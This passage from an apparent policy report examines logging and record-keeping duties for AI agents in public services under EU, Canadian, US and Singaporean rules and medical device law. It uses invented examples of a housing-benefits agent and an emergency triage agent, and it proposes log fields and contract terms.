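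Canadian departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. For example, the Government of Canada issued a first assessment in April 2024, when it began testing an AI tool for its payroll backlog on synthetic data, and a second in August, when testing moved to production data. It suggests more frequent reviews for systems that have high volumes, operate in a fast-changing environment or are at Level III or IV.

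Four months between versions may be unusually quick. The Government of Canada's open data portal gives dates for six immigration assessments. Five of their records changed after release, and the latest change to each came four to thirty months later. Two of these records changed on the same day in November 2024, which looks more like routine record maintenance than two new assessments.

The scope guide gives examples of changes that do and do not count as significant. Article 27 has a different test, under which the deployer must update the assessment if any of its listed elements has changed or is out of date. Applied to the benefits agent, the two tests would probably give these results:

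| Change | New Canadian assessment? | Update under Article 27? |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud host moves the agent to another data centre | No | No, unless it creates new risks |
| The integrator installs a security patch | No | No |
| The integrator substitutes a more capable language model | Yes, as an upgrade of analytical capabilities | Only if the risks or the oversight change |
| The agent gains a tool that reads bank transactions | Yes, as a change in functioning | Probably, because the risks change |
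| The city also uses the agent for free school meals | Yes, as a related service | Yes, because the process and the people change |
| The integrator rewords the agent's instructions | Only if its behaviour changes significantly | Only if the risks change |

The Canadian test starts with the software, while the European test starts with how the software is used. The third row shows the weakness of the European approach for a city that uses an agent. A new model could change who is refused without changing the city's description of its process, and the city would have a duty to record the new risk only after noticing it.

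M-25-21 leaves more to the agency, which sets its own schedule and procedure for reassessment but must monitor for changes in the system, its data and its context. Under the UK standard, the department updates the published record after significant changes, so it has to judge which changes are significant.

The Canadian questionnaire also has a gap, because its questions suit a scoring model better than an agent. One question is whether the algorithm will "continue to learn and evolve as it is used". The city could truthfully answer no, since the language model does not learn from the claims, even if the developer replaces that model every few months. The examples of "generative" models are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, statistical methods far older than language models. The department must state whether the system connects to other IT systems, but not which tools it may call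 or whether it may hand work to another company's agent. The city would have to put those facts in the free-text boxes.

A full reassessment every month would be expensive, and officials would soon start copying the previous month's answers. It would be more workable to run a fixed set of, say, 500 closed claims through the agent after every change and use the results to decide whether to reassess. Because a language model's output can vary even on the same claim, the city would first run the unchanged agent twice. If those two runs differ on six claims, a difference on eight after a change in wording means little, but a difference on 40 is a reason to reopen the assessment.

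The city should always compare the current agent with the version it last assessed. If it compares each month's agent only with the previous month's, a dozen small changes can pass one by one and together produce a very different system. Some changes should reopen the assessment regardless of the test results, such as a new data source, a new group of claimants, a new power to act without the officer, or a hand-off to a company new to the chain. The test also depends on the city knowing that something has changed, but the model developer may update its service without telling anyone.

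For smaller changes, a dated entry in a change log attached to the assessment is enough. The entry should identify the change, the test result and the official who decided that no new assessment was necessary. If a claimant later argues that the city assessed one agent but used another on her claim, that official can at least explain the decision.

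## Specifying what the system must log

An impact assessment can promise an audit trail without specifying what it must contain. The city has to specify this before the integrator builds the benefits agent, because nobody can recover an event that the software never recorded. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, the record-keeping rule for high-risk systems, lists fields to log only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition.

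### What Article 12 requires

Article 12(1), set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. This is a design duty, so it falls on the provider, and for a system like the benefits agent it applies from 2 December 2027. Logging that the integrator builds for the pilot and removes at launch would not meet it, and neither would notes that an officer types by hand.

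Article 12(2) requires a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. It gives three reasons for logging, and the system must be able to record the events relevant to each. It does not specify which fields to log.

One reason for logging is to spot situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. Risk means a threat to people's health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable for such a product. If a rent table goes out of date and the agent starts recommending wrong refusals, the log should help someone notice. People can spot a modification in the log only if it shows when the model, the instructions or the tools changed, so a buyer has good grounds for insisting on version numbers, although Article 12 does not mention them.

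The log must also support post-market monitoring, the provider's duty to keep collecting data on how its system performs after the sale. Where relevant, that monitoring includes the system's interaction with other AI systems. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that this does not cover interaction between the components of one system. The Commission's draft guidelines would probably treat the benefits agent and the agents it calls as one system, so its two hand-offs may count as internal interactions that the provider need not analyse.

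The remaining reason for logging is to let the deployer monitor the system in operation. The city follows the instructions for use when it does this, and the provider writes them, so the provider greatly influences what the log must support. If the instructions require monthly checks of how often officers reject a recommendation, the log has to make those checks possible. If they only require the city to watch for outages, a log of outages may be enough. A city that wants more should ask to see the draft instructions during the tender.

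### The field list that applies only to biometric systems

Article 12(3) is the only part with specific fields. The log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

These fields are compulsory only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, correctly applies the list only to these systems. But because the article contains no other concrete list, a buyer may well find this one in a compliance guide or a supplier's checklist as the minimum for every high-risk system.

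These four fields would be a poor minimum for the benefits agent. The log would record that a run started at 10:40 and ended at 10:43, that the agent consulted the income register, and that a particular officer signed, but not whether the agent read the landlord's letter. A supplier that offers these fields as proof of compliance has probably copied them from the wrong kind of system.

Mahale concludes that the Act sets no minimum log content for any other use on the Annex III list. The paper's example is credit scoring, but the same is true of public benefits.

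### What the authorities can demand

Under Article 21(2), a national authority can make a reasoned request for the automatic logs, and the provider must give access to those under its control. Mahale places this right between market surveillance authorities' access to a system's documentation, training data and test data and their access to its source code. They can see the source code only when the documentation and data have proved insufficient.

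Article 21 gives the authority access only to what the provider chose to record. That access is also limited to logs the provider controls, so in a chain of suppliers the integrator can hand over its own trace but not the model developer's logs of the 12 model calls. Article 21 gives the city and the claimant no access, so they have to rely on other rules or on the contract.

The right applies from the same date as the logging duty. Mahale notes an awkward gap before then, because providers have had to investigate serious incidents since August 2026 and, until they inform the authorities, must not alter the system in a way that could hide the causes. A provider may therefore have to find out why its system caused serious harm before the Act requires it to keep the logs that would explain it.

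### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards are supposed to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one written for Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO, the international standards body, and CEN, its European counterpart, avoid duplicating work under a 1991 agreement. ISO supplies the technical specification, and CEN fits it to EU law and maps its own clauses to the Act.

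The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so a company that claims to follow the European standard will have to follow parts of the international one too.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the 2025 version of the ISO draft, describes a log entry that can hold a timestamp, an identifier for whatever produced the entry, an event code, the data itself and a severity rating. It groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

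| Trigger | Examples in the ISO draft | What it could mean for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, user requests and their outcomes | The income lookup times out |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, model drift, inputs outside the system's domain | Refusals rise sharply in one district |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions | An officer overrules the recommendation |

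The information that each entry must contain is mostly about faults. In VDE's summary, it includes error codes and messages, the severity and impact of the error, the operation that failed, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. That is useful when the income register is down, but the failure that matters most to a claimant may not look like an error. If the search returns her landlord's letter and the model overlooks it, the software will detect no fault in any component.

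Parts of the ISO draft fit agents. It lists "decision handoffs" and "multi-model coordination" as possible sources of log data, along with communication between a system and its components. However, it says only that a log "can" draw on these, and in a standard "can" expresses a possibility while "shall" expresses a requirement. The corresponding "shall" requires logging to make events traceable to one another only if that is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A supplier that does not want to link its steps could dispute any of these three conditions.

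An annex to the ISO draft contains an information model, which is a sample data structure with a table of event models. The annex is informative, so following it is optional, and VDE notes that the draft does not impose a fixed schema. Two suppliers could therefore both conform to the draft but produce logs that need different tools to read. A city that changes integrator would then have to maintain both tools to read all its records.

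The European draft defines an event more broadly than most engineers would. According to CEN, an event can be an expected change that does not happen. A skipped income check would therefore count, provided someone had recorded that the agent was supposed to make one, which is another reason to log the agent's plan.

The same draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was operating like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. The definition mentions neither the claimant nor the city. A log could meet it by showing that the agent worked as sold, without showing why it recommended refusing a particular claim.

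DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the European draft, closely follows Article 12. It has separate headings for events that help analyse hazards, events that point to a substantial modification, events for post-market monitoring and events that help the deployer. It also has a separate clause for remote biometric identification, which supports the narrow reading of Article 12(3).

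How much a provider must log depends on the hazards it has identified. Under CEN's text, the provider sets the level of traceability by answering questions about each hazardous situation, starting with whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs at least until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The city should read the provider's answers, because a provider that thinks of a wrong refusal as a delayed payment will log less than one that thinks of it as a possible eviction. The ISO draft also requires the provider's documentation to justify its criteria for deciding which events to log, and the buyer can ask for that justification.

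### If the standards arrive late

By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, had entered public enquiry, when national standards bodies comment. The enquiry closed on 20 August. Neither document is ready to rely on. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page still lists the German edition of the ISO standard as a project, and CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty applies.

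That date may well slip. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* describes exceptional measures meant to deliver the AI Act standards by the end of 2026, including publication straight after a positive enquiry vote, but the planned date already misses that target. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the planned date, so one of the two dates will probably have to move. Outsiders have had trouble following the work, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to address this.

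Article 12 applies even if the harmonised standard is late. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to that standard. Until then, the provider has to show directly that its logging meets Article 12. The Commission can also write and adopt common specifications as a substitute, and these carry a similar presumption. A city would be unwise to plan on another postponement, though suppliers may hope for one.

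If there is no standard, the benefits agent's integrator would check its own work without official criteria, because Annex III systems outside biometrics go through internal assessment whether or not a standard exists. A provider of biometric systems may have to bring in an outside assessor if there is no standard.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out. One check for human oversight is whether the system records its actions and decisions in tamper-evident logs, which show any later alteration. They took this check from an auditors' manual and do not present their list as a definitive reading of the law.

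The Commission also gave the standards bodies little direction. Mahale found that the Commission's request specifies logging in 32 words, which require the bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12. The request therefore refers back to the Act, which leaves the detail to the standard. Standards bodies sell the European draft and show its opening pages for free, so Mahale is too pessimistic in treating it as unavailable to the public. A city writing a specification now should probably buy a copy.

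### A law with no word for agents

In September 2026, Mahale searched the six parts of the AI Act that cover documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems. The words "agent", "agentic", "multi-agent", "orchestration" and "reasoning" do not appear in them. "Step" appears once, and refers to a step in developing the system. "Traceability" appears once, in Article 12(2), without a definition.

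The technical documentation must describe how software components build on and feed into each other, but it does not record what happened on a particular claim.

A law built around purposes arguably doesn't need this vocabulary. Article 12 doesn't mention neural networks either, and nobody doubts that it covers them. If skipping income checks is one way the benefits agent harms claimants, a skipped check is an event relevant to risk, and the system must be able to record it, whatever engineers call it. Mahale accepts that nothing in the Act prevents logging at this level.

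The reply is right about coverage but doesn't settle how much detail the provider must log. Suppose one integrator logs all 40 steps of every claim, or 800,000 entries a year, while a competitor logs three entries per claim, for the start, the recommendation and any error, or 60,000 a year. If the shorter log includes the model version, it could still show that refusals jumped after an update, which is the kind of risk Article 12 is about, but not what happened to one claimant's letter. Both companies could argue that they comply, and the one with the shorter log might well submit the cheaper bid.

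A regulator could reject the shorter log as inadequate for a system that affects people's housing, but it would have to argue from the word "appropriate", probably after the harm had occurred. A city can avoid that argument by writing the steps into its specification.

### Guidance that names agents

Singapore has instead issued guidance for organisations that deploy agents, which its ministry MDDI announced in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the current text, version 1.5, dated 20 May. The framework from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, begins with the core components of an agent. Its advice includes limiting the tools an agent can reach, controlling its identity and access, and making its actions traceable.

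European buyers are likely to give identity less attention than it deserves. Suppose the benefits agent, the translation agent and the housing officers all query the income register through a single city account. The register's log then shows only that the city looked up a claimant's earnings. If the claimant asks who did so and why, nobody can say whether it was an officer or software. Giving each agent its own identity, and recording which permission it used, solves the problem cheaply.

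Article 12 is binding but leaves the detail to the provider. A city can supplement it by writing the advice in Singapore's framework, which is not binding in Europe, into a specification that its supplier has to meet.

### A model specification for the benefits agent

The table below lists the fields the city could require. The Act lists no fields for a system of this kind, so "Law" means that one of the purposes in Article 12(2) would be hard to serve without the field. "Draft standard" means the field appears in the ISO draft, sometimes only as an option. "Buyer" means the city has to ask for the field, either because neither source covers it or because it is optional in the ISO draft but the city always needs it.

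| Field | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **For each run** | | |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and settings | Model 4.1, instructions of 3 March | Law (modifications) |
| Recommendation | Refuse, income above the limit | Law (monitoring) |
| Failures and fallbacks | Income register timed out, agent used last year's figure | Law (risk) |
| Identifier that every step shares | Run 004417 | Draft standard |
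| Officer's intervention | Approved against the recommendation | Draft standard |
| Claim number | HB-20931 | Buyer |
| Agent's plan, and any change to it | Income check dropped, with the reason the agent gave | Buyer |
| Times at which the officer opened the file and signed | 11:02 and 11:09 | Buyer |
| **For each step** | | |
| Time | 10:42:07 | Draft standard |
| Component that acted | Rent calculator | Draft standard |
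| Type of step | Document retrieval | Draft standard |
| Hand-off to another agent | Letter sent for translation | Draft standard |
| Step number, and the earlier step whose output it used | Step 17, using step 16 | Buyer |
| Input and output, or a reference to stored copies | Landlord's letter, document 5 | Buyer |
| Date of any outside data | Rent table of 1 April | Buyer |
| Company that ran the step, and its own reference for the call | Translation firm, call 88213 | Buyer |
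| Identity and permission that the agent used | Benefits agent, read-only access to income data | Buyer |

Only three of the 17 fields have a legal basis, and a supplier could dispute even those. Outside the EU, the city would normally have to ask for them itself. To get an answer to her question about her letter, the claimant would need the link between steps and the inputs and outputs, and the buyer has to ask for both. A log could therefore satisfy the Act and follow the ISO draft without helping her.

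Several of the buyer's fields come from Mahale's specification, a list of 12 requirements that no provider has yet tried to meet. The specification distinguishes a record good enough to show what happened, in order, from one good enough to re-run a single step and measure how much that step mattered. The table is meant to produce the first kind.

The latter is much harder, as a simple four-step example from the same paper shows. One step is a retrieval that largely determines the outcome, and an earlier step has no effect on it at all. If an investigator repeats either step and lets everything after it make fresh random choices, both steps appear to lower the outcome by exactly the same amount, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the later steps reuse their original random draws, the irrelevant step falls to zero and the retrieval stays at 0.5. (Even this can fail: in about one run in ten, the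 retrieval also shows zero.)

The log would therefore have to record where each random choice came from. Mahale estimates that this costs nothing at the design stage, but nobody can add it afterwards. The city should ask for this record if the integrator runs an open model on servers it controls, but will probably not get it if the agent runs on another company's closed model.

The field for inputs and outputs is the most sensitive because it could fill the log with payslips and medical letters. The log should instead hold a reference to each document and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. The document itself should stay in the case file. The officer's times help to show whether a review was real, but they also let managers time their staff, so before collecting them the city should decide who may see them.

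Before settling the list of what the system must log, the city can test it with an invented claim that has a landlord's letter attached. The city gives the claim to each bidder's demonstration system and asks for the log. Someone who didn't see the run should be able to find the letter in the log and tell whether the rent calculation used it.

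## Buying medical software

The supplier of a benefits system has wide discretion over what it logs. A company that makes medical software has less, because device law has for decades required manufacturers to document their products and investigate failures. A public hospital therefore gets better records than a city does, but the improvement is mostly in records of the product rather than of each decision.

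In a second invented example, a public hospital buys a triage agent for its emergency department, which sees 200 patients a day. The agent reads the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs, looks up the medical history and recommends one of five levels of urgency, which a nurse approves. One evening it gives a man with chest pain the second-lowest level. He waits three hours and turns out to be having a heart attack. His records contained a discharge letter about an earlier heart attack, and his family want to know whether the agent read it.

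### When software counts as a device

Device duties apply only to software that is legally a medical device. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US device regulator, interprets that exclusion.

The software must meet four criteria to qualify. It can't analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, it must give its recommendations to a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the intention must be that the professional does not rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating an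 individual patient.

The triage agent would probably fail the last criterion, since a nurse with two minutes per patient can't review the whole history. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring even lower-risk software under the FDA's oversight. A similar agent that sorts routine referrals for a doctor with a week to read them might be exempt. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment.

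The FDA's commissioner presented the revised guidance as a way to promote AI innovation. However, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance does not specifically mention AI and that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment. A buyer therefore has to work out what "the basis" of a recommendation means for an agent that took 25 steps to reach it. The model's own explanation is no more reliable here than it is for a housing claim.

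The review criterion is the part of US device law closest to the family's question, but software that meets it can be exempt from device law altogether. Its supplier may then have no legal duty to keep the product and failure records that a device manufacturer keeps. The criterion also doesn't require anyone to save what the nurse saw on the screen. A hospital that buys exempt software should ask for both kinds of record.

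In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation. An independent certification organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. The triage agent could be in a class above IIa, since a wrong recommendation can kill someone.

### Records of the product

The manufacturer has to assemble extensive documentation before the triage agent reaches the hospital. The risk file lists each foreseeable hazard, such as the agent underestimating a heart attack, along with the measures that control it and evidence that they work. The design file links the software's requirements to the tests that check them.

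IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, requires manufacturers to record the software's configuration. They list the components and versions in each release, approve changes before making them and keep a history of both. The standard is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it and European manufacturers commonly follow it. It sorts software by the harm a failure could cause, from class A (no injury) to class C (death or serious injury), and requires more documentation for the higher classes.

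The standard calls a component "software of unknown provenance" if the manufacturer doesn't have its development records. The manufacturer records each such component's title, maker and exact version, and checks the maker's published lists of known faults where the software's class requires this. A language model from another company almost certainly belongs in this category. If its developer serves whatever version is current under a single product name, the triage agent's manufacturer can't record the exact version.

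Since 2 February 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation in the United States has required device manufacturers to follow ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, with some additions by the FDA. It also ended an exemption that had kept reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews from FDA inspectors. An inspector can now ask to see any audit the manufacturer has done of the model developer.

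The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires technical documentation on the device and its variants, design, risks and benefits, and test results. It also requires a plan for monitoring the device after sale.

The manufacturer keeps most of these files, and the hospital mainly receives the instructions for use. Even with full access, the family would learn how well the agent recognised heart attacks in testing and which version was on sale that month, but not whether it had read the discharge letter.

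### Records of complaints and failures

The second set of records begins when someone suspects that a device has caused harm. US manufacturers must keep complaint files. They generally have 30 days to report to the FDA a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that injured no one but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

If the man with chest pain dies and the agent may have contributed, the hospital must also report to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, it normally reports only to the manufacturer. It has no federal duty to report a malfunction that injured nobody, but it may choose to.

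The hospital must also keep a file on the event, including its deliberations about whether the event was reportable. This is one of the few places where device law requires a record of reasoning about a single case, but the requirement covers only the hospital's reasoning about whether to report. The file includes the agent's reasoning only if someone saved the trace and attached it.

In the EU, manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if it involves a death. They must also collect data on how the device performs in ordinary use, even if no one has complained, and summarise the results in regular reports. The data can reveal patterns that no single hospital would notice, such as agents underrating chest pain in women.

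Both systems work better for a broken infusion pump than for a language model that misses a letter. A broken pump stops or sounds an alarm, but the model still produces a fluent recommendation. If the nurse blames the bad outcome on a busy evening and nobody else suspects the software, no one will open a file.

### Records of use

Suppliers often offer "Part 11 compliance" as proof of a good audit trail. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations is the FDA's rule on electronic records and signatures. It requires secure, time-stamped audit trails of operator entries and actions that create, change or delete records. A change must not hide the earlier entry.

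The rule covers electronic records that other FDA regulations require, so it can apply to the manufacturer's complaint files and to data from a clinical trial of the agent. It doesn't generally apply to the hospital's ordinary patient records. An audit trail of what operators did would show that a nurse changed the urgency level at 20:14 but, unlike a trace of what the agent did, need not show the 25 steps behind the original recommendation.

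Health-privacy logs are more useful to the family. The US privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, but lets them choose which fields to log. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space regulation will begin to give patients in the EU the right to see who opened some of their records, when, and which data they opened.

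If the agent has its own account and the log lists individual documents, the lack of an entry for the discharge letter would be strong evidence that the agent never opened it. An entry would not prove that the agent used the letter, because it could have opened the letter without passing it to the step that set the urgency level. Some agents copy the whole patient record at the start, in which case the log can't show even whether the agent opened the letter.

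### How long the records last

The periods below are minimums, and they differ by record and by holder.

| Record | Holder | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| US quality-system records | Manufacturer | The device's lifetime as the manufacturer defines it, and at least two years from release |
| US adverse-event file | Manufacturer | Two years from the event or the device's expected life, whichever is longer |
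| US adverse-event file | Hospital | Two years from the event |
| Part 11 audit trail | Whoever keeps the underlying record | As long as that record |
| HIPAA security documentation | Hospital | Six years from its creation or from when it was last in effect |
| EU technical documentation | Manufacturer | Ten years after the last device went on the market, or 15 for implants |
| EU patient access information | Health data access service | Three years from each access |

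HIPAA requires hospitals to keep security documentation for six years. It is not explicit about whether raw access logs count as security documentation, so a cautious hospital would keep them for six years too.

Retention periods based on a product's lifetime don't suit software well. A manufacturer that replaces its agent every few months could argue that each release has a short life, and discard the records US rules require for that release after two years. The European rule is safer for patients. If the last copy of the agent goes on the market in 2033, the manufacturer must keep the technical documentation until 2043.

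None of these periods guarantees that the trace of one patient's triage will be kept. If the trace is part of the medical record, how long it is kept depends on the rules for medical records, which can conflict with the duty to delete personal data.

### A plan for changes, and a change nobody planned

A medical device manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the regulator authorises along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan. Buyers in other sectors have no such tool for updates. Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise these plans in December 2022.

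The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts. The first describes the specific modifications. The second, the protocol, covers the data, any retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. The plan can't give general permission to improve the product, and the device has to stay within its intended use.

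A month later, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices over their whole life. The draft covers what manufacturers should submit about their data, how they developed and tested the model, and how they will monitor it after release. It adds more to the records kept about the product than to the records of individual patients' results.

For the triage agent, a plan could allow the manufacturer to move to a newer version of the language model twice a year. The protocol might require the agent to recognise at least 480 of 500 past emergencies in a test. The current version recognises 485. If a new one recognises only 470, the manufacturer keeps the old version and files the failed test result.

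Now suppose the model developer makes that same switch without telling anyone, and the manufacturer discovers it ten days later. About 20 of the hospital's 200 daily patients are emergencies, so the new version has processed about 200 emergencies. At its 6% miss rate, it would have missed about 12 of them, compared with about six at the old version's 3%. The planned test would have caught the problem, but the manufacturer could not run it before the hospital used the new model on patients.

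The plan doesn't protect the manufacturer legally either, since it authorises only changes that follow the protocol. The manufacturer may have been supplying an unauthorised version of its device for ten days. Its files would also contain the wrong version, which would mislead anyone who later investigated the case of the man with chest pain.

A daily test of 50 cases is only a partial remedy, because the agent would miss an average of 1.5 before the switch and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Testing all 500 cases each day would show the change much more clearly, but the agent would then process two and a half times as many test cases as patients.

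It's better to prevent the switch, either by running an open model on servers the manufacturer controls or by buying access to a fixed version. Fixed versions eventually expire, so the plan should say what happens if the old version is about to disappear and no successor has passed, even if nurses would then go back to triage without the agent.

The EU AI Act's allowance for changes planned at the first conformity assessment serves a similar purpose. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) wants device law to distinguish more clearly between changes that need approval and those a manufacturer can make without prior notification. That would help with planned updates but wouldn't solve the problem of unannounced switches, because the manufacturer can't classify a change it doesn't know about.

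### How device law and the AI Act fit together

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two lists. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, alongside those laws. Very little of the Act applies to products covered by the laws in Section B, which are supposed to incorporate equivalent requirements.

Machinery moved to Section B in July 2026, but medical devices stayed in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the Parliament had wanted to build the AI requirements into each sector's own law, giving medical technology a single route to compliance. The Council wanted the AI Act to apply alongside those laws, and its position prevailed. The triage agent's manufacturer will therefore have to comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, including Article 12 on logging.

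Manufacturers may not have to duplicate all their work to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. One integrated assessment covers both laws, according to *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, manufacturers can also include the Act's quality-management requirements in their existing quality system for devices.

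The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit the Act's duties because a Section A law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The provisions it may limit include Article 12, on creating logs, and Article 19, on the provider's duty to keep them. Equivalence would be hard to show for either, since device law has no general requirement to log each use. The Commission can't use this power to remove the hospital's own duty to keep logs, because that duty is in Article 26, which is not on the list.

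Devices generally have until August 2028, but this agent may have less time because Annex III separately lists triage systems for emergency patients, and the duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council settled that a system on both lists uses the assessment procedure in device law, but their recital on the dates doesn't cover such systems. A hospital would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

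The arrangement may not last, because on 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform of device law (COM(2025) 1023; European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, explains that the proposal would move medical devices to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then stop applying to them, though the Commission could introduce specific requirements later.

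The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* reports that the Council adopted its own position on 8 December. Parliament and the Council have therefore yet to agree on a text.

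Observers disagree about how much the move would matter. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which discussed the earlier attempt to make the same change through the AI amendment, warned that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk duties. The campaign group did not believe that copying the Act's requirements into device law would make up for this loss. Team-NB saw no difference for developers, because the requirements would simply have moved into device law.

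TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, also warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell independent testing, so it has a commercial interest in strict rules.

Whether the requirements would survive depends on who must copy them into sector law, and by when. They must be copied into machinery law by 2 August 2028, but the December 2025 proposal for devices, as the Petrie-Flom Center describes it, would allow the Commission to act without requiring it to. The campaigners' fear therefore seems better founded than Team-NB's reassurance, at least for logging, which existing device law covers least.

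The triage agent might be an exception even then. The Act's exclusion for Section B products covers systems that are high-risk because of product law. Emergency triage is also high-risk under Annex III, so on the present wording the agent could still have to meet the Act's full requirements when software that reads X-rays no longer did. A hospital buying both would then have to keep logs for only one. Specifying the same logs for both would be simpler.

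### What other buyers could borrow

The city that buys the benefits agent could ask for a component list like the one in IEC 62304. The list would include the versions, which the log should already record, and the known faults of any third-party components. Most integrators should already have this information, and asking for it before signing the contract would show the city if one can't name its model version.

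A change plan would also transfer fairly well. The city could reuse the closed claims that help it decide when to reassess the agent, and agree in advance which updates the integrator may make and what test result would block a release. There would be no regulator to authorise the plan, so the city would have to find someone competent to judge the pass mark on its behalf.

The threshold for incident files in device law is death or serious injury, but few wrong benefit decisions cause either, so the city needs a different one. It could open a file whenever a wrong recommendation may have caused someone to lose their home or left them without rent money for a month. The file should include the trace, saved on the day the problem is first suspected, and the reasons for telling or not telling other claimants.

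Two features of device law would transfer badly. A device's intended use stays fixed for years, but housing benefit rules may change every April, and treating each new rule as a new product would be unworkable. Medicine also gets quicker feedback. The man's heart attack revealed the triage error within hours, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may borrow the rent from her sister and never appeal. If the city waits for complaints, it could record almost no incidents while the agent makes the same mistake every week. It would have to look for errors, for example by asking an officer to decide 50 refused claims again each month without seeing the agent's recommendations.

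## Writing record duties into the contract

Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, recorded the transactions at every counter. The supplier, Fujitsu, kept these records in an audit store on its own systems. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, over shortfalls that Horizon showed in their accounts. In December 2019 the High Court in London found, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, that faults in Horizon had caused such shortfalls many times.

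Sub-postmasters could not search the audit store. Post Office staff could get an extract only by sending Fujitsu a query about a particular branch and period. The contract gave the Post Office an annual allowance, usually quoted as 720 queries, and Fujitsu could charge for more. The Post Office had more than 11,000 branches, so this allowed about one query a year for every 15 branches. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, and in many of those cases the Post Office had prosecuted without obtaining the audit data.

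An extract did not always make clear what had generated a transaction. In 2013 Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, looked into a disputed reversal at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The standard extract did not make clear that Horizon had generated the reversal automatically, so it looked as if the sub-postmaster had made it.

The Post Office could have bought more queries, so the contract was not the main cause of the scandal. But an allowance makes investigators ration the evidence. Suppose the benefits agent's integrator offers the city 100 free traces a year and charges €150 for each additional one. If claimants contest 2% of the 20,000 decisions, the city needs 400 traces and pays €45,000 for the 300 over the allowance. To save money, someone in the housing team will soon suggest requesting traces only for serious cases, though the team won't yet know which cases are serious.

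### The American clause, from March to October

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schemes for the whole federal government, has probably come closest to covering an agent's steps in a standard public contract. It issued the first draft of its clause on 6 March 2026, along with an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

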